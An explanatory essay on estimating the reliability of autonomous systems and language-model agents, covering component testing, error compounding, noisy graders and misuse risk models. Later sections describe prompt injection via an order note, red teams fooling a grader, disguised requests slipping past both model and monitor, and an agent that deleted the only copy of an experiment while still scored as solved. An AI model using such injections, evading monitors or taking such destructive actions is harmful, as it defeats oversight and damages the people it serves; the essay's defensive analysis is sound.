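Engineers can also start from what the controller needs from perception, an approach called assume-guarantee reasoning. They look for an assumption about the perception module's outputs under which the rest of the system is always safe. If they can then show that the module meets the assumption, the whole system is safe. In the braking example, the assumption is that the detector never misses the obstacle three times in a row, which is a far better specification for a component test than 90% accuracy.

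*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that generates such assumptions automatically. The method first checks that the controller would be safe with perfect perception, which exposes faults in the controller. It then works backwards from the unsafe states to find the weakest sufficient assumption, which allows every sequence of outputs that keeps the system safe.

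No one can prove that a large neural network with a camera meets the assumption in all conditions, so the team proposes checking the assumption while the system runs. This could help when the environment changes unexpectedly, but the monitor usually has access only to the network's estimates, not the true state. Three frames with no detection could mean three misses or an empty road. A monitor that had to guarantee safety from the detector's output alone would stop the car on every empty road, so it needs another source of information, such as a second sensor.

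### Perception errors in simulation

A Markov chain with a few thousand states can't represent a busy junction, so developers run large numbers of simulated drives instead. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) describes how the British company Five had to choose between simulating light, radar reflections and sensors in full detail and giving the planner a perfect list of the objects around the car. Full simulation takes a lot of computation. The perfect list takes little, but it makes the planner's task much easier than real driving.

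A perception error model alters the simulator's record of where every pedestrian is before passing it to the planner, for instance by shifting a pedestrian half a metre or leaving one out. Unlike error injection, which can use any error an engineer wants to study, a perception error model has to reproduce the real module's errors, at the rates and in the situations in which they occur. It is a probabilistic abstraction that developers sample from, and it has the same weaknesses as other such abstractions. The real perception module never runs in these simulations, so they also can't reveal a perception error that is missing from the data behind the error model.

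Running more simulations does not correct a wrong error model, just as more images do not correct a wrong abstraction.

### What a few real runs can show

A small number of real runs can expose a large mistake in a simulator. Suppose the developers stage 30 ten-frame approaches on a test track, with a soft dummy as the obstacle. A simulator that treats misses as independent predicts an average of 0.2 collisions across the 30 runs, but a real car with clustered misses would have about four.

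The frames from these runs are even more informative than the collisions. In the first nine frames of the 30 approaches, the detector would miss the dummy about 27 times in total. If misses were independent, about three of these would be followed by another miss, but in reality about 16 would be. Developers would see from this that the simulator is wrong and which part of it to correct. They should therefore compare the simulator with reality on intermediate results, such as runs of misses, the distance at first detection and the braking distance, as well as on final outcomes. If they adjust the simulator to match the 30 runs, they need new runs to test it again.

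Real runs are much less informative when failures are rare, which also limits road testing. If a simulator predicts one collision in a million approaches and the true rate is 100 times higher, the real car still has a 97% chance of completing 300 approaches without a collision. Intermediate results help only if rare collisions have the same causes as ordinary errors. The 300 runs might confirm how the detector's misses cluster in daylight but provide no evidence about a fault that occurs only when low sun shines on a wet road.

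The CARLA experiment had plenty of runs, but all of them took place in the simulator that had supplied the detector's data. The agreement is evidence that the interval model represents the simulated car. Checking whether the simulated car represents a real one would require tests of a real car approaching an obstacle.

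## Do these methods work for systems built from language models?

The methods for combining test results still apply to systems built from language models, but reliable inputs are harder to get. An agent's steps affect one another, its modules change often, and another language model, which also makes mistakes, does much of the marking. Developers of an agent that answers customers and moves money also depend on test results even more than engineers modeling a braking car do, because nobody has equations for the agent comparable to the well-known physics of braking.

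So far the refund agent has had four modules. A current agent would typically have more.

| Module | In the refund agent | A way to test it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Reads the message and chooses the next step | Questions with known answers |
| Instructions | State the shop's rules and the agent's task | The same cases with different wording |
| Retrieval | Finds the order and the refund policy | Queries with known answers |
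| Tools | Look up accounts and move money | Ordinary software tests |
| Memory | Keeps notes from earlier conversations | Questions about an earlier conversation |
| Checks | Approve or block each payment | Payments that staff have already sorted |
| Human review | An employee approves large refunds | Known errors mixed into the queue |

Developers call the program around the model the scaffold, or harness. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a loop in which the model reads the situation, chooses an action, receives the result and updates its memory. In this arrangement, a person must approve consequential or irreversible actions before they take effect.

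### Ten steps at 98%

Suppose a refund takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If the steps fail independently and any error ruins the refund, the agent succeeds on

0.98¹⁰ = 81.7%

of cases. If its checks catch and correct half of the errors, only 1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the success rate rises to 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4%.

Alenezi gives a similar example, in which 20 steps at 95% succeed only 36% of the time, and calls the formula an upper bound in practice because errors can cascade. Whether that is right depends on what the 95% measures. The probability of a run with no errors is always the product, over all steps, of

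P(this step is right | all earlier steps were right).

If each step succeeds 95% of the time when all earlier steps were correct, the formula gives the exact probability of an error-free run. Cascading errors don't change this probability, because they can begin only after the first error. Some runs may also recover from an error and succeed, so if error-free runs always succeed, the formula gives a lower bound on the agent's success rate.

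### Do steps fail independently?

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested whether multiplying success rates on single subtasks predicts success on a chain of them. They work at Postman, which sells software for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. They gave 19 models single subtasks, such as renewing an expired login, and chains of up to 20 subtasks in the same simulated environments. Multiplication predicted that the models would complete 41.4% of the 20-subtask chains, but the models completed 74.4%. Both figures leave out two environments whose longest chains no model completed. Including them lowers the observed rate to 60.9%.

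Part of the gap comes from the grading. A chain's grade depends only on its last subtask and the earlier results that subtask needs, so an agent can fail some intermediate subtasks and still pass. Correlation between subtask failures is the other likely reason. A model that handles the early subtasks in an environment tends to handle the later ones too, and in a series system, correlated failures leave more runs without any failure than independent failures would.

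In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 runs from agents doing software engineering, computer use and science, and had people mark the first mistake in each.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
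| Task solved despite a mistake | 72% | 19% |

If the software-engineering rates held throughout a long run, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. These runs averaged 28 steps. An engineer who knew only the 4.8% figure and assumed that errors were independent would expect 25% of 28-step runs to be free of errors. The correct figure is 0.97²⁸, or 43%, because the errors bunch together in fewer runs.

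The recovery rates show how much the estimate can depend on the assumption that half of all errors are caught. In the ten-step example, 18.3% of runs contain an error. The agent succeeds on 95% of cases if it recovers in 72% of those runs, but on only 85% if it recovers in 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference in recovery rates to feedback from the environment. A failing software test exposes a mistake that the agent's own reasoning overlooked, while the computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but could not fix them. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

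The jump from 3% to 40% doesn't prove that one error causes the next. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out about such observational results, hard tasks produce more errors throughout, which would create the same pattern. But some of the effect is probably real. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined failed runs on three benchmarks and estimated that the agent seemed to repeat or build on its own earlier mistakes in 20%, 33% and 48% of them. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the share of mistakes that were new, rather than following from earlier ones, fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that independent errors are a useful starting assumption but not an established law, and that long runs tend to go either well or catastrophically wrong.

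A better model therefore needs at least three rates. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses the probability q that a step introduces an error, the probability r that the agent recovers at the next step, and the probability b that the error turns into a failure. If q is 2% and r and b are both 10%, the agent has about a 40% chance of getting through 100 steps without failing. Halving q increases that chance to 63%, while raising r to 40% instead increases it to 68%. Engineers can estimate all three rates from logged runs, but not from tests of single steps.

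Even this model would miss many failures. Rahman and colleagues found no decisive mistake in about 43% of the failed runs, where the failure built up gradually. A structure function whose only inputs are whether each step was right or wrong cannot explain those runs.

### Component scores and end-to-end results

In component tests, Wan and colleagues' models passed 93% of single subtasks. In 77% of their failures on 20-subtask chains, the models made all the required changes but then gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. Nearly all of these failures came from two of the nine environments, so they reflect a weakness at one particular connection rather than a constant effect of long tasks. An interaction factor represents this kind of weakness.

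Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, found a similar pattern in a review of 164 scholarly works and about 150 other records. Many apparent failures of the model began elsewhere in the system, and measured improvements in one part often did not improve results on finished tasks. The review is structured but not exhaustive, and Jarmak notes that the strength of the evidence varies by topic. In one of its examples, the submission rate was a misleading intermediate measure. In 1,750 runs on 50 tasks, one of four models submitted work every time, but only 44% of its submissions solved the problem.

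The average success rate also hides how an agent fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For consistency, they run every task several times and average

(2pₜ − 1)²

over the tasks, where pₜ is the share of runs that succeed on task t. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks scores 1. An agent that solves each task 80% of the time scores 0.36. A shop could route the first agent's bad cases to an employee, but it wouldn't know which of the second agent's cases to route.

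Researchers tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made tools fail with 20% probability. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little. Most models handled tool failures well, while sensitivity to rewording varied a lot. The tests used only one scaffold per benchmark. The overall reliability score is an average of indices, so a score of 0.85 does not mean that the agent fails 15% of the time, and the score cannot be used in a structure function.

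Repeated runs also complicate joint analysis, because runs of the same task are not independent demands. In Wan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 mini passed 68.5% of runs. If each run passed independently with that probability, the model would pass all five runs on 15% of tasks, but it did so on 42%. Entering five runs of each of 20 refund cases as 100 independent demands would therefore make the posterior too narrow. Wan and colleagues calculated that treating 55 runs from 11 environments as independent would roughly halve the width of their confidence intervals.

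### The argument for testing components

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that coding benchmark scores are treated as measures of the model when they measure the whole system. Their main evidence is the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Nine scaffolds using the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 58.0% and 79.8%. Different organisations built and submitted these systems, so settings other than the scaffold may have differed too.

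They want benchmarks to score components as well as complete runs, just as software engineers use both unit tests and integration tests. A complete run can take hours and produce a single pass or fail, which doesn't show what to repair. They answer the objection that only end-to-end scores reflect real use by saying that they want both kinds. They work for Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents and so has an interest in measuring them separately, but their argument agrees with the earlier calculations.

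### Changing one module at a time

The most direct way to measure a module's effect is to replace it and change nothing else. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) did this with three models and four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. The models solved 11, 10 and 10 tasks with a scaffold that lets them call tools directly. They solved 8, 7 and 6 with ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates written reasoning and actions. A difference of three or four tasks could be chance for any one model, but ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three. Another scaffold tripled the gap between two of the models, which suggests that the effects of model and scaffold aren't simply additive.

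*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components around a small language model. These are some of the results on 100 mathematics problems.

| Components added to the model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Tools | 22% |
| Tools, reflection | 33% |
| Tools, reflection, reasoning | 43% |
| Tools, reflection, reasoning, memory | 42% |
| All of these and planning | 24% |

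The study summarized each component's effect with its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average change in the score when the component is added, taken over every order in which the components could be added. The value was +19.4 percentage points for tools and −5.7 for planning. But adding planning to the other four components lowered the score by 18 points, about three times its average effect. A developer deciding whether to remove planning from the full agent needs this 18-point figure rather than the average effect.

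*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) reports that modules with higher Shapley values consistently improve results when combined. This may be true when modules mostly help one another. The mathematics results are a reason not to rely on it, although a larger model might handle all five components better.

### Hierarchical models of agent results

A hierarchical Bayesian model can estimate such effects from an incomplete set of combinations. In a typical version, the log-odds that an agent succeeds on a task are

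μ + (effect of the model) + (effect of the scaffold) + (effect of the task) + (effect of this pairing of model and scaffold).

The effects of all models come from a common distribution, like the failure rates of the 48 computers in Wilson and colleagues' example, and the same is true of scaffolds, tasks and pairings. The pairing effect is another form of interaction factor. For a pairing that nobody has tested, the analysis can only draw this effect from the spread seen in other pairings, so the forecast is suitably uncertain.

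*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to individual runs in eight research environments. The choice of language model explained the largest share of the variation, and the scaffold explained less. This need not contradict the Terminal-Bench results, because these shares depend on what a study compares. If the language models range from weak to strong and the scaffolds are similar, the language model will account for most of the variation. The Terminal-Bench comparison held the language model fixed, so any differences it found had to come from something else.

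*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) used a similar classical analysis. Differences in task difficulty accounted for about 33% of the variation in scores, differences between benchmarks for 26%, and unexplained variation for 24%. That leaves about 17% for models, scaffolds and all their interactions. An agent's measured success rate therefore depends heavily on which tasks the tester picks. For the refund shop, choosing test cases that match its real customers may matter more than choosing between two good models.

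### Modules that keep changing

Like the modules of the captioning program, a language model has no precise specification of a correct output. Gorinova and colleagues describe the same problem in coding benchmarks, which often judge a program by tests derived from one accepted solution and so can reject another that works equally well. Without a specification, the figure for a "98% module" applies only to a particular set of cases and a particular way of marking them.

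The modules also change. Commey (2026) notes in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* that providers often update their models, sometimes without changing the name. Vinay (2025) warns in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* that such updates can break previously stable behaviour. If the shop's provider updates the model every month and the shop can run 300 complete cases in that time, even a perfect record supports only the claim that the version tested has a failure rate below about 1%. The earlier version's record helps only to the extent that the shop can justify believing the new version is no worse.

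Instructions are easier to change than models, and a change that looks harmless can make the output much worse. When Commey added general rules to the instructions of a small model that answered questions from retrieved documents, the number of answers that passed checks on citations and content fell from 26 of 30 to 9. Stricter instructions about the form of the output helped the same model on a data extraction task. These were small tests on small models, but they are a good reason to treat every edit to the instructions as a new version of a module and rerun the recorded cases.

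### When the grader makes mistakes

The shop can check refund amounts against its database, but it needs a person or another language model to judge whether a reply was accurate and polite. Let θ be the agent's true success rate, q₁ the probability that the grader passes a correct case, and q₀ the probability that it fails a wrong one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the observed pass rate as

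p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Suppose the grader passes 98% of correct cases and fails 70% of wrong ones.

| True success rate | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 84.4% |
| 90% | 91.2% |
| 99% | 97.3% |
| 99.9% | 97.9% |

This grader overestimates the reliability of weak agents and underestimates that of strong ones. It also can't distinguish the last two agents well, although one fails ten times as often as the other. In 10,000 cases handled by the best agent, it would report about 207 failures, of which only seven would be real. Supporting a claim of very high reliability with such a grader requires people to recheck the reported failures and a sample of the passes.

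Solving the equation for θ corrects the estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1),

with q₀ and q₁ estimated from cases that people have also marked. An observed rate of 91.2% then gives the correct 90%. But if the shop estimated q₀ from only 20 wrong cases, its standard error is about 10 percentage points, and moving q₀ by that much in either direction moves the corrected estimate to 88% or 91%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader barely distinguishes right from wrong, because the denominator is then close to zero. In a joint Bayesian analysis, the shop can treat q₀ and q₁ as two more unknowns and add the human-marked cases to the likelihood. It should mark cases from its own agent, since a grader may share that agent's errors.

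A clean test record is weak evidence of reliability if the grader misses most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language-model grader that monitored an agent handling real transactions and detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If such a grader detected each failure independently with a probability of one in five, the zero-failure formula would require 15/p cases instead of 3/p. No number of clean cases can rule out a kind of failure that the grader never detects.

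Graders do even worse at finding where a run went wrong, which developers need to know to get evidence about components from complete runs. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in each failed run. The best results were 26.8% in software engineering and 32.3% in computer use. A much smaller model that they trained on human labels did better. Until such graders are more accurate, developers who use them to assign failures to modules should treat their answers as uncertain evidence in the reliability estimate.

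The test cases can be faulty too. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, reports that one study found flawed tasks in seven of ten agent benchmarks. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks in one of the seven. In another study, replacing the language model that simulated the customer changed agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. Caban proposes multiplying the validity of the tasks, the simulated customers and the grading, so that 70%, 80% and 75% would give an overall validity of 42%. Caban acknowledges that this is a rule of thumb, and nobody has shown that these percentages behave like independent probabilities.

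### When someone else chooses the inputs

All estimates of reliability assume an operational profile, but a fraudster's requests don't follow it. In the first example, the refund agent failed on 1% of ordinary requests and 20% of requests from customers with two open orders, or about 2% overall. A fraudster who discovers this can place two orders every time, and the agent will then fail on 20% of the fraudster's requests. In general, the failure rate under attack is the highest f(d) the attacker can find, instead of the average Σ π(d) f(d).

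An attacker can also try again. If a trick works with probability f on each independent attempt, it works at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

A trick that works once in 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of working at least once in 3,000 attempts. A real attacker would probably need fewer, because they can learn from each refusal what to change.

Prompt injection is a particular weakness of language models. The model receives its instructions and the customer's text in the same form, so a customer can write text that looks like an instruction, such as "refund approved by manager" in an order note. Vinay points out that many systems just join the two texts. Ordinary robustness tests don't measure vulnerability to prompt injection. Rabanser and colleagues' reworded requests were meant to keep their original meaning, and their study explicitly excludes attacks.

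Developers use red teams, people who try to defeat the system. These teams can find faults that routine tests miss. Wan and colleagues' grading program had passed automated checks, but a reviewer who then tried to fool it succeeded with six attacks. But a red team's failure to break a system is hard to turn into a probability. It supports a claim about attackers with similar skill, time and knowledge, and later attackers may have more of all three.

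Attackers also weaken the case for redundancy. The shop's model and checker may rarely miss the same improper payment in ordinary use, but an attacker can look for a message that gets past both. Measures that don't depend on the profile are more useful. The rule that blocks refunds larger than the original payment holds for every message, so the shop can calculate the most it could lose on any one order.

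### Harms that nobody can test directly

Developers can observe some harmful behaviour safely in a closed test environment. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, three quarters of them irreversible. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the run was still scored as solved, so a test that recorded only success would have missed the deletion.

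Analysts can't let criminals use a language model against real companies to see how often they succeed, so they build a risk model, which divides the harm into steps and estimates each one. A safety case can then use the result in its argument. The safety case for Dong and colleagues' underwater robot started from a tolerable accident rate and derived the failure rate allowed for the robot's classifier. Analysts can use the same reasoning for a language model, starting from a tolerable amount of harm to work out how often the safeguards may let a dangerous request through.

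*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) uses a scenario in which cybercriminals attack large corporations. It starts with the criminals and their attempts, continues with three steps that each have a probability of success, and ends with the economic damage. In simplified form,

expected damage = number of attempts × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × damage per successful attack.

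The study asked experts to estimate only one of these probabilities, that of creating the malware, because several benchmarks test the coding skills involved. They had to assume that the attacker could already use the model's full abilities. Evidence about safeguards therefore has to be used separately, to estimate the probability that the attacker gets that access.

As an invented example, suppose criminals attempt 200 attacks a year. They succeed at the malware step 10% of the time on their own and 20% with the model's help. They succeed at the other two steps 30% and 20% of the time, with or without the model. That gives 1.2 successful attacks a year without the model and 2.4 with it.

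The developer tests two safeguards separately. The model wrongly helps with 10% of disguised requests, and a monitor misses 20% of the harmful answers it sees. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance that a request gets past both. A red team then makes 60 attempts on the complete system, using a harmless task of similar difficulty, and five get through, a rate of 8.3%. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of five or more successes would be only about 0.7%, so the two sets of results conflict. The most likely reason is that a disguise that gets past the model also tends to get past the monitor.

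If an attacker can make 20 independent tries before the developer closes the account, the results are as follows.

| Source of the estimate | Chance that an attacker gets help | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect safeguards | 0% | 1.2 |
| Separate tests, multiplied | 33% | 1.6 |
| Test of the complete system | 82% | 2.2 |
| No safeguards | 100% | 2.4 |

The separate tests suggest that the safeguards prevent about two thirds of the additional attacks, but the test of the complete system suggests that they prevent less than a fifth. The red team could test the model and its safeguards together without harming anyone, but the estimates for everything after the malware step still rely on expert judgement and records of past attacks.

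Multiplying average probabilities can also understate the harm. Suppose an attack has three steps, and half of attackers succeed at each step 50% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate per step is 30%, so multiplying averages gives a 2.7% chance of completing the attack. But the skilled attackers complete all three steps 12.5% of the time and the others 0.1%, so the overall rate is 6.3%. The actual rate is higher because success is correlated across steps, which raises an agent's success rate in the same way.

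*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents AI misuse scenarios as Bayesian networks. It estimates the risk without AI, then adjusts the estimates for individual factors using indicators such as benchmark results, and samples the network to get a range of outcomes. A network represents differences in skill only if its builders include them. The builders can also overlook a connection. For example, if agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, testing each agent alone would not reveal it.

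These models are better at comparing safeguards than at predicting how many attacks will happen. In the invented example, the number of attempts and the probabilities of the other two steps affect every row of the table equally, so errors in them do not change the share of additional attacks that the safeguards prevent. This does not hold if the AI model's help encourages more criminals to try or makes the other steps easier.
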